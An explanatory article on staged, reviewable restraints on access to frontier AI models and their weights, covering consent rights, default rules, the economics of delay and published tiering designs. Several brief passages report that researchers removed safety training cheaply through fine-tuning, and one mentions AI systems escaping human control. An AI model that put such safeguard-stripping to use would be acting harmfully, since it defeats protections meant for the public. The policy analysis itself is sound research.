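# Staged, reviewable restraints on access to advanced AI capabilities and model weights

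## What a staged, reviewable restraint is

A staged, reviewable restraint is an arrangement for opening access to a sensitive capability in steps. The holder withholds the capability for a set term or up to a set level, the parties agree in advance when they will review the restraint, and access widens only when a named party consents. Governments have used such arrangements for uranium enrichment, encryption, satellite images and pathogen research. AI developers and the US government now use versions of them for the strongest AI models, often because they have become good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

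### The three parts

A fixed restraint is a limit on access that holds for a stated term or up to a stated level, regardless of what the parties later want. For example, "no public release before 1 July" sets a term, and "no enrichment of uranium above 5 percent" sets a level. A developer that withholds a model only until it changes its mind is not under a fixed restraint, because it can reverse its decision at any time.

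A joint review is a scheduled assessment by the party that holds the capability and at least one other party, and the next stage depends on the result. A consent right is a named party's power to allow or refuse a further step.

Together, these form a sequence in which access stays narrow for the first term, the parties review it, and the party with the consent right decides whether to open a second stage with its own limit and review date. The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 follows this pattern, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026): a two-year joint study, enrichment only if both governments then agree in writing, a 5 percent enrichment cap at any plant using American technology, and a second study before that cap can rise to 20 percent. For AI, *A Safe Path to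 Open Weights* (2026), by the developer Thinking Machines, outlines stages that begin with a limited group of users, widen to monitored public use and may end with anyone being able to download the model. The company says that the last stage does not follow automatically from the earlier ones. It also says that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each move, which is the hard part of any joint review.

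Many staged releases lack one of the parts of a staged, reviewable restraint. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI presented its model GLM-5.3 but held back the downloadable version because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The company missed its announced release date and published the files on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote, that vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before access widened. The release therefore had stages and outside testing, but Z.AI itself imposed and lifted the hold, and the missed date suggests that the hold's length was not very fixed either.

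### Consent each time, or once for a whole class

Consent rights come in two forms. Under case-by-case consent, the holder approves each transfer, use or customer separately. Under advance consent, the holder gives one approval for a class of future steps, on stated conditions.

Suppose a government has a consent right over an AI model that is very good at attacking computer networks. It could review each customer's application individually. Or it could consent in advance, for the next five years, to use by any hospital, bank or power company that meets a written security standard. Individual approval lets the government learn from each case and change course, but it creates queues, and officials may decide similar cases differently. Advance consent lets a hospital plan, but the government gives up most of its control when it signs, because it can then refuse a hospital only by showing that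 the hospital broke a condition. The most important parts of an advance consent are therefore its conditions and who checks them.

A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. Such a programme can run on either form.

### When the review ends in disagreement

A default rule determines what happens if a review runs late, produces unclear results, or leaves the parties' positions unchanged. The restraint either lapses unless the parties renew it or continues unless they lift it.

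In a hypothetical case, a developer has built a model that writes working attacks on software. On 1 January the developer and its government agree to limit the model to sixty vetted organisations for six months, and to review the limit together in June. In June the developer reports that its filters stop nearly every dangerous request. But the government's testers got around the filters in two days, and the government wants to keep the limit for another year. Both sides have evidence and are sincere, but they have not agreed by 30 June, when the six months end.

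Suppose the restraint lapses on 1 July unless it is renewed. The developer can then open the model to the public unless it has signed an extension, so the government has to offer concessions to get that signature. It might settle for three months when it wanted twelve, or promise a quicker review of the next model. The developer also benefits from delay. If it hands over test access late and argues about methods until the end of June, it can open the model without having persuaded anybody.

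Now suppose the restraint continues unless lifted. On 1 July the sixty organisations remain the only users, and the developer needs the government's approval to widen access. It might offer to permanently limit attack-writing to vetted users if the government lets the public use everything else. The government now gains from delay, and it can delay without ever formally refusing by understaffing the review team or asking for one more round of tests.

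The model, the evidence and the two opinions are the same in both versions, but one sentence in the agreement changes which side has to persuade the other. If the restraint lapses, the developer is allowed but not required to release the model, so it alone decides, even if it later becomes cautious and the government becomes eager. If the restraint continues, nothing is released until both agree. A right of consent may therefore give its holder very little control if the restraint expires while the parties are still talking.

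The US Atomic Energy Act contains both rules. According to the Arms Control Association, an ordinary nuclear cooperation agreement takes effect after 90 days unless Congress blocks it, but an agreement that the president has exempted from one of the Act's nonproliferation criteria takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution of approval. Supporters therefore have to win a vote to approve an exempted agreement, while opponents have to win one to block an ordinary agreement and, as The Straits Times notes in *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, would need a two-thirds majority to overcome a presidential veto.

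Drafters can soften either rule, for example by allowing one automatic sixty-day extension before a lapse, or by sending a deadlock to a third body that both sides accept. Among AI proposals, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) includes a clear example of the continuing kind. Under this proposal, the developer takes the model offline after a serious incident and may not redeploy it until an independent review approves. Which default is wiser depends largely on whether a mistaken release can be corrected, and in AI that depends on what the developer released.

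### What there is to restrain in AI

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who publish weights don't publish the training data and code. With served access, people instead use a model that runs on computers its developer controls, through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). The developer can therefore monitor, change or withdraw the access.

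Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lay out the range between secrecy and full openness: models that nobody outside can use, models behind one application, models behind an API, models that customers may retrain through an API, and then several degrees of download. A restraint can attach to any of these, or to something narrower:

- The weights themselves. The developer may keep them, lend them to approved parties, or publish them.
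- Served access, which the developer can limit to some users, to some countries, or to a number of requests per hour.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new examples. It deserves a restraint of its own because users can train good behaviour out of a model as well as train skills in. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning service without ever touching the weights.
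- Versions with fewer safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a served model from helping with dangerous requests, such as trained refusals and filters on what goes in and comes out. A security researcher may need a version that does not refuse to discuss an attack.
- Particular uses, such as advanced cyber work. The public can have the same model for everything else while the developer reserves this use for vetted customers. O'Brien and colleagues also list limits on which outside tools a model may operate and on how far it may act without a person's approval.

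Once the weights are public, anyone willing to take a little trouble can get around every other restraint on the list, because the filters run on the developer's computers and the model's refusals can be removed. Toh and Jain report one case in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

A developer could in principle publish weights that lack the dangerous capability. Tse and colleagues regard filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. They concede that a user can still supply the missing information while the model runs. Researchers have also tried to confine chosen capabilities to separable modules that the developer leaves out of the release, but so far only at small scale. For now, developers of frontier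 models mostly have to choose between releasing the full weights and withholding them.

### What the holder can do after release

With served access, the developer keeps many options for restricting a model, which O'Brien and colleagues sort into five groups: blocking some users or admitting only listed ones; capping the number of requests; reducing what the model can do, for instance by filtering outputs or withdrawing a customer's fine-tuned version; forbidding certain uses; and shutting the model down. The developer can also patch the model, and because it runs on the developer's own computers, the fix reaches every user at once.

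These powers weaken with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that other products hadn't yet come to depend on either. A model that has been part of hospitals' and power companies' systems for a year is much harder to switch off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers list safety-critical customers beforehand, so that they can keep serving those customers while cutting off everyone else. Withdrawing access also doesn't remove what users already have, such as a working attack the model wrote before their accounts were revoked.

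Once the weights are published, the developer loses most of these options. The file can spread to thousands of places within hours, and every copy works without contacting the developer. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual users, but a determined person needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A licence can forbid misuse, though *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes against the express terms of their licence. People also retrain, merge and repost the weights, so a safety test of the original is weak evidence about the safety of later versions. Tse and colleagues mention encryption schemes under which a downloaded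 model would run only with an authorised key. These might one day make recall possible, but nobody has shown them working on a frontier model.

| Kind of access | Can the holder see the use? | Can it limit or patch? | Can it take access back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served access | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, at a cost to users who depend on it |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's computers | Yes | Yes, including customers' own versions | Yes, at a similar cost |
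| Download for approved users | Only what those users report | Only if they install the fix | By contract, unless a copy leaks |
| Open weights | No | Only if users choose to install the fix | No |

Every restraint on weights depends on security as well as on the agreement, because theft can produce the outcome in the last row without anyone's consent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

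The asymmetry matters for the default rule. In the invented case, if the restraint covers only served access and its lapse on 1 July turns out badly, the developer can put the model back behind vetting on 10 July. But if the restraint covers the weights and the developer publishes them on 1 July, no later review can undo the release.

### Questions for any arrangement

The replication lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a model outside the restraint. The adaptation buffer is the period in which few actors have the capability and others can prepare for its spread, for instance by repairing their software. Suppose a developer withholds a model for six months, but a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model after four. The replication lag is four months, and the adaptation buffer is at most that long. For the remaining two months, the restraint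 limits almost no one except the developer's own customers.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the welfare effects of withholding weights, recommends that a developer put its release decision in a memorandum stating the period the decision covers, the groups it affects, the evidence, and what would reopen it. An arrangement with more than one party needs a few more entries:

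- What does the holder withhold: weights, served access, fine-tuning, a version with fewer safeguards, or one kind of use?
- For how long, or up to what level, and is that longer than the likely replication lag?
- Who reviews it, and does anyone besides the holder take part?
- On what evidence? A reviewer who sees only the holder's own test results is in a weaker position than one who can test the model.
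- Who consents to the next step, and does that party decide case by case or in advance?
- What happens without agreement?
- Can the parties undo the step if it proves a mistake, and how much harder does that become after a year of use?

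## Theory: when delay, review and consent are worth their cost

The economics of waiting also starts from whether the parties can undo a step. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land when nobody can restore it afterwards and nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. A planner can wait, learn more, and build later only if what they learn favors building. Building now removes that option, so waiting can be better even when building now has a positive expected return. A planner who compares only today's expected costs and benefits misses this by treating the decision as now or never. The argument doesn't require the planner to dislike risk.

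The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Publishing model weights is about as irreversible as building on wild land, but giving users access to a model on a provider's servers is mostly reversible.

### A worked example

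The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a new model that people could use for two periods. Releasing the model yields benefits worth 10 per period. With probability 0.2 the model is dangerous, in which case it also causes damage worth 40 per period. All values are for society as a whole, and a benefit next period counts as much as one today.

If the developer publishes the weights at once, each period is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average, or 4 in total. Bad news after the first period changes nothing, because nobody can recall the weights.

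If the developer instead waits one period for a review that identifies every dangerous model, the first period is worth nothing. In the second period, the developer publishes only if the model is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The developer could also offer served access from the start and withdraw it after one period if the model proves dangerous. The first period is then worth 2 and the second is worth 8.

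| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect review, then publish if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Served access at once, withdrawn if dangerous | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Waiting is worth 8, twice as much as publishing immediately, but a developer applying a now-or-never test would publish immediately because 4 is more than nothing. Waiting gives up 2, the expected value of the first period. The information is worth 6, because a developer who waited and learned nothing would still publish in the second period and get 2 instead of 8.

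Served access does best because the developer gets the first period's benefits and can still withdraw access afterwards. If a dangerous model caused damage of more than 50 per period, served access would lose value on average in the first period, and waiting would be better. If a share *u* of the damage continues after withdrawal, for instance because users keep the attack tools they have already made, served access is worth 10 − 8*u*, which is less than waiting once *u* exceeds a quarter.

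Whether waiting is better also depends heavily on how likely danger is. If the probability were 0.1 instead of 0.2, immediate publication would be worth 12 and waiting for a perfect review only 9. The two are equal at a probability of 1/7, or about 0.14.

### A review that misses things, and a rival that doesn't wait

Real reviews miss some dangerous models. If a review catches only a fraction *d* of them, the developer publishes the rest, each worth 10 − 40 = −30 in the second period. Waiting is therefore worth 8 − 6(1 − *d*). This is 5 if the review catches half of dangerous models and 4, the same as immediate publication, if it catches a third. Below a third, waiting is worth less than immediate publication, falling to 2 if the review catches none.

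One third is a fairly low threshold, but only because the first period is worth so little here. If danger is less likely, the developer gives up more by waiting and the review has to be better.

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of an equivalent model at the start with probability *q*. If it does, the public gets the same benefits and damage whatever the developer does, so waiting gains nothing. If it doesn't, waiting for a perfect review gains 8 − 4 = 4. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 4(1 − *q*), which is 2 at even odds and zero if the rival is certain to publish.

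In this simple version, the rival can make waiting pointless but never harmful. Waiting can be harmful if the review itself reduces the payoff. A review that reduces it by 1 is not worth doing if the chance of a rival release exceeds three quarters. A rival that publishes halfway through the hold is an intermediate case. The replication lag therefore matters as much as the quality of the review.

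### When only use reveals the danger

Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Some information about AI arrives this way, for example when researchers invent better tests or when another developer's similar model causes an incident. But other information comes only from use, because thousands of users try things that no tester thought of. If most of the relevant information comes from use, a developer that holds a model back from everyone will know little more at the end of the hold than at the start, and would learn more from a small, reversible release.

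Two formal models from business economics support small first steps, though neither concerns public safety. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can wait, run a pilot or fully deploy an AI system. Faster expected progress makes AI more attractive overall but can make full deployment today less attractive, because a better system will soon overtake the one the company commits to. Piloting gains most when the lessons carry over to the next system. *Real Option AI* (2025) treats a developer's releases as a series of steps that differ in how hard they are to reverse. It predicts frequent small updates and rare big moves. In the model, when debt distorts the timing of a company's releases, it does so only through the step that is hardest to reverse. If that is right, and if other financial pressures work like debt, outside reviewers should concentrate on that step, which for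 an AI developer is usually publishing the weights.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general result about waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. A hospital that needs a defensive tool this month, for instance, would get little help from a safer one next year. The worked example doesn't show this exception because it simply adds up the benefits from each period.

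### Time for others to prepare

So far the only reason to wait has been to learn whether a model is dangerous. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the developer already knows it is, if other people use the time to reduce the danger.

This argument starts from the falling cost of AI. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, because chips had become cheaper and training methods more efficient. They distinguish two consequences: more people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else gets it later. They argue that how well society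 can protect itself depends on how much time passes in between.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She argues that governments can monitor the frontier by watching the few organisations with the largest computing clusters, but that keeping a fixed capability from all terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets harder every year because the necessary hardware keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land falls under suspicion. She concludes that a permanent ban on access would be invasive and ineffective, and that governments should delay the spread a little and prepare for it.

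She describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay a capability's wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for months or years. Researchers can also forecast a capability earlier, since people can only start preparing once they know what to prepare for. Her example is trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) sorts possible preparations by where they interrupt the harm. For example, a company whose staff may receive convincing fake emails written by criminals using AI can make staff contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to attempt. It can train staff and limit who may open sensitive files, so that the attack is less likely to succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gains less.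 Toner's list, which she offers as a non-specialist's sketch, includes better security at infrastructure operators, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment.

The argument for delay assumes that someone uses the time to prepare. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a dangerous model causes damage of 60 per period in an unprepared society and 20 in a prepared one. With the same 0.2 probability of danger, a period of open release has an expected value of −2 without preparation and 6 with it. If people prepare during a one-period delay, they avoid the expected loss of 2. If nobody prepares, the delay only postpones that loss by one period.

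There is good reason to doubt that people will prepare without being pushed. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which institutions identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Any step can fail, they say, for lack of shared awareness, money, skill or international coordination. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time, but people still have to use that time to repair software and train staff.

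Even a well-used buffer may not be enough. Toner warns that it could be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Pilz and colleagues add that some fields may favour the attacker so strongly that even a better model doesn't help the defender. Their example is a protein model that may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker model.

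### Who gets the head start

Two papers from July 2026 model the timing of AI releases formally, and they differ mainly in what they assume about attackers.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a developer chooses how many weeks defenders get a new model before everyone else does. Defenders and attackers then race over a few software flaws. For each flaw, the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or derive one from the patch after it ships. In each one-week round, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on which model it has.

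If both sides always have the same model, better models help the defender very little. As the shared model improves from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly change. Both sides speed up, but users still install patches at the old pace, so the attacker has more weeks to do damage. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26 and the defender's losses drop by more than a quarter. Withholding the model from everybody gives the defender no such head start. For the move from Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, to Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one.

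This result is more trustworthy on whether to give defenders a head start than on how many weeks it should last. The language model GPT-5.1, playing a panel of five expert personas, estimated the success rates from benchmark scores. Landolt and colleagues varied those estimates at random, and a head start for defenders remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. But they had no data on how much delay hurts a developer, so they chose a value within the range where a head start of intermediate length is optimal. Most importantly, the game leaves out theft and rival developers, so attackers cannot get the new model, or anything like it, before the head start ends.

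*Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops that assumption. Attackers look for a substitute while the developer withholds the model, and the head start succeeds only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the attackers find one and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy (so that deployment takes 1/*m* years on average), *s* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *T* the length of the head start in years. The probability of success is

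*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*)).

If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Extending it indefinitely barely raises that figure, because the attackers usually finish first. With the paper's baseline rates, under which defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Those rates are illustrative assumptions, but the calculation shows that speeding up the defenders can help far more than lengthening the restraint.

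The paper also changes how to interpret the rival in the worked example. A rival's model may be available to a foreign intelligence service but not to a small-time criminal or a small hospital. The restraint then no longer delays the intelligence service, but it still delays the criminal and, unfortunately, the hospital. On average, restriction gives well-equipped attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. This doesn't settle whether to publish, because publication also gives the capability to criminals who had no substitute.

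In the paper's comparison of four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards come out best in 44 percent, a defender-first period in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the range over which the assumptions vary. Controlled access comes out best in 8 percent of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32 percent when they are wide. So the model is more useful for finding out which facts matter than for choosing a policy.

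In Landolt and colleagues' game, withholding the new model from everyone achieves nothing because defenders improve only by using it. But many of the preparations Toner lists, such as stockpiling masks, need no AI. Withholding a model from everyone may therefore make some sense against biological threats, even if it makes little sense for software security, where defenders need the model to find the flaws.

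### Agreements that expire on purpose

The parties to a shared restraint also have to be willing to sign it, often before they know who will gain from it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this problem for agreements between states, which learn how an agreement divides the gains only by living under it. If they sign a permanent agreement, one side may have to live with a bad division indefinitely. If they sign for a limited term and plan to renegotiate, each side risks a bad division for only one term. The more uncertain states are about the division, the more likely they are to want a limited term.

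The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised and steadied the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. A permanent division would have been nearly impossible to agree on, but the agreement had a limited term, so the countries didn't have to settle the shares for good.

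Renegotiation is worth less when the parties can't tell what the agreement did. Koremenos calls this problem noise, meaning that outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A later study, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), tested related predictions on a random sample of international agreements. States used limited terms more when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less when such terms cost more. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) similarly found that states tend to renegotiate treaties protecting foreign investors after learning more about the treaties' legal and political consequences.

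When a developer and a government negotiate over a powerful model, the developer doesn't know how much business a restraint will cost it, and the government doesn't know how much danger the restraint will prevent. Both can accept a six-month restraint more easily than a permanent one. Noise in the evidence is likely to be a serious problem, though. If cyberattacks rise after the first stage, the parties may not be able to tell whether attackers used this model, another one or none. Served access helps because the developer can log what users ask for.

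Coffee exporters who disliked their quotas could bargain for different ones in the next round, but if a restraint on model weights lapses and the developer publishes them, later negotiations cannot restore the restraint for that model. A limited term therefore preserves the chance to correct a mistake only if the restraint continues by default or if whatever follows its expiry is reversible.

A calendar date may also be the wrong trigger for a review. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends reopening a release decision when a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, when running such models becomes much cheaper, when users remove the safeguards, or when defenders fail to deploy the protections they promised. The government may also change before the review. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* studies negotiations by governments that may lose the next election,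 and notes that a successor may not honour what its predecessor signed. A developer that accepts a two-year restraint in return for a fair review has to consider who will be in office when the review comes.

### What a consent right can cost

A consent right adds two hazards of its own. The argument for both rests on incentives rather than on measured behaviour in AI reviews.

The first is hold-up, which means using the power to block something valuable to extract a payment. In the worked example, if the review has found the model safe, release in the second period is worth 10, of which perhaps 6 would go to the developer as profit. If the restraint continues until the government consents, the government can demand anything worth up to 6. It might ask for cheap access for its own agencies, a data centre in a particular region, or the developer's silence about an unrelated law. If the demand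 is worth 5, the developer will pay it rather than lose 6, even though the payment has nothing to do with safety. With several veto holders, the deal can fail altogether. If three agencies each demand 2.5, the developer could afford any one of the demands, but the total of 7.5 exceeds its profit, so it abandons a release that everyone knows to be safe.

A developer that expects this treatment has reason to avoid the review, for example by understating what its model can do or moving to another country. Drafters can reduce the problem by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, setting a deadline for a reasoned answer, or using advance consent, under which the government bargains once, before the developer has a finished model at stake. Each of these also limits how an honest government can respond if it discovers a danger nobody had listed.

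The other hazard is that reviewers may block safe models to protect their own careers. If criminals use an approved model to attack a hospital, there are victims, headlines and perhaps a parliamentary inquiry. But few people will trace it back to the reviewer if another hospital never finds a flaw that a blocked model would have found.

In the worked example, approval for one period gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous, so approval is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is below one in four. A reviewer who gets the full blame for the loss but only a tenth of the credit for the gain will approve only if that probability is below about 3 percent.

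Such caution can cancel the benefit of the review. If the review also blocks a fraction *f* of safe models, waiting is worth 8(1 − *f*) − 6(1 − *d*). A review that catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also blocks half of the safe ones makes waiting worth 3.4, less than the 4 from publishing at once without review. If reviewers under an agreement are judged only by the bad releases they prevent, they will be pushed towards this result. Their assessment would also have to include the safe releases they delayed, counted by someone other than the reviewers.

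The developer will not always resist an overcautious reviewer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and keeps its customers dependent on it, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so the developer may welcome a long hold on its weights. A developer may also publish too early if openness wins it market share while others bear the damage. Landolt and colleagues likewise warn that a developer that bears the cost of delay may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society. Agreement between a developer and a government is therefore weak evidence that a restraint is the right length, especially if the people who would have used the model to defend themselves have no part in the review.

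## Published designs for staging access to AI, and the case for open release

Most designs for staging access to AI separate using a model from having a copy of it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses the title term for letting people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer sets use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from altering the model or building their own version without those limits. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, allowing some uses, banning others such as spam, and judging the rest case by case.

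Shevlane thinks publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to write text. Users had a useless file unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes much the same range of access as Bengio and colleagues, in six levels from fully closed to fully open, but includes staged release as a separate level. In a staged release, the developer opens a system in steps over a predetermined time and uses the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms. OpenAI released its model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access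 first and planning to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, before the company had decided to release them.

Solaiman doesn't say when a model should move from one level to the next. Shevlane mostly leaves that decision to developers, but suggests that governments could set standards for it, or that a central repository could host many developers' models under common access rules. Two more recent designs are meant to fill this gap.

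### Downloads for credentialed researchers

Özcan and colleagues propose what they call a staged-release playbook for developers who want to publish weights. Put in order, Özcan and colleagues' recommendations come to roughly this:

1. Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, set risk thresholds and publish testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.
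2. The developer tests its model against specific threats. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer can publish the weights.
3. If the model exceeds a threshold but would clearly benefit science, the developer lets only credentialed researchers download it. Others can use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they work with the model but never receive the weights.
4. If even that is unsafe, the developer doesn't release the model, possibly ever.

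The evidence could take the form of a safety case, a written argument that states precise safety claims, gives evidence for each and explains how the evidence supports the claims. The institutes would define the thresholds, but the developer would apply them and make the decision. Özcan and colleagues don't give an outside body the right to consent or refuse, and they set no date for reviewing a model placed in the third or fourth group. They expect the tiers to change as technology improves, for instance if better watermarking or tracing makes it safer to release more capable models.

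Agreeing on thresholds will be hard. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised biological design tools and found that these couldn't produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that making a biological weapon still required substantial expertise. But an institute might just keep monitoring if it relied on the first report, or restrict downloads straight away if it relied on the second.

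The controlled downloads follow the example of dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to genetic and health data under security conditions. However, one leak is enough to make a model public. Solaiman considers restricted downloads unreliable because researchers share files with colleagues, although she thinks the restriction still creates a barrier. Suppose 200 researchers receive the weights and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If each researcher's chance is only 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one leak is still about 18 percent. Controlled downloads therefore make most sense for very small groups or for models whose leak would be bad but tolerable, and the sandbox is the better choice for anything more dangerous.

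### Tiers set by a system's most worrying feature

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model would let regulators, instead of developers, decide who may have a system. It would assign each AI system, including any agent built on a model, to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Intended users | Weights | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Students, teachers and the public, who may stay anonymous | Open | None required |
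| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses, with more identity checks as capability rises | Open or restricted, depending on capability | Users identified and use recorded |
| 3. Frontier | Vetted organisations with approved purposes | Not publicly downloadable | Identity, use and origin of the system |

A system's tier depends on four axes. The first is capability, which a regulator can estimate from the amount of computing used in training, benchmark scores, and tests of dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Toh and Jain want the danger tests to count most in deciding between Tiers 2 and 3. Training compute should only set a minimum tier, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

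The second axis, autonomy, runs from level 0, where the system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Level 3, where the system works for long periods with authority to take outside actions, already pushes it towards Tier 3. The third axis is how serious the consequences could be in the field where people use the system, such as aviation or financial markets. The fourth combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence that the system is safe.

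If each axis indicates a tier from 1 to 3, the system's tier is the highest of the four:

*T* = max{*T*(capability), *T*(autonomy), *T*(domain), *T*(usage and safety)}.

Suppose a company offers a mathematics tutor for schools. Its purpose and field suggest Tier 1, but its underlying model's capability puts it in Tier 2. If the company later lets it run unsupervised for days and order supplies for the school, its autonomy would push it towards Tier 3. Taking the highest value stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with a harmless label, but it also makes false alarms more common. If each axis overrates one harmless system in twenty, and the errors are independent, the rule overrates almost one in five.

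The fourth axis includes a test of whether a system's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. Testers retrain the model on harmful examples, as a hostile user would, and check whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Until the developer supplies evidence that the safeguards hold, a system that fails or hasn't been tested either gets the narrowest access available in its tier or moves up to a more restrictive one.

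Few open-weight models that rely on trained refusals are likely to pass this test, since retraining removes the refusals so easily. Toh and Jain also cite research finding that even harmless training data could weaken them. A strict version of the test would prevent the open-weight release of most highly capable models unless developers find safeguards that are much harder to remove.

Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers could do it themselves, which is quick but unverified. Legislators could write thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain instead recommend that an independent body, such as a national safety institute, certify each assignment. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical rules. The certifying body would then hold something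 close to a consent right.

One weakness is that an open-weight system can change tiers after release. A Tier 2 model might do nothing but answer questions at release, but a user can later give it tools and let it act alone for days. By then the regulator can't restrict it. Another is that the formula doesn't account for time or for what people can already download elsewhere. If a rival publishes an equivalent of a Tier 3 model, the original stays in Tier 3 because its capability hasn't changed. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but not to end it.

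### Publishing the weights after a delay

A developer can avoid tiers and thresholds by promising to publish the weights on a certain date. The next stage then begins on that date, but only if the developer decides to keep its promise.

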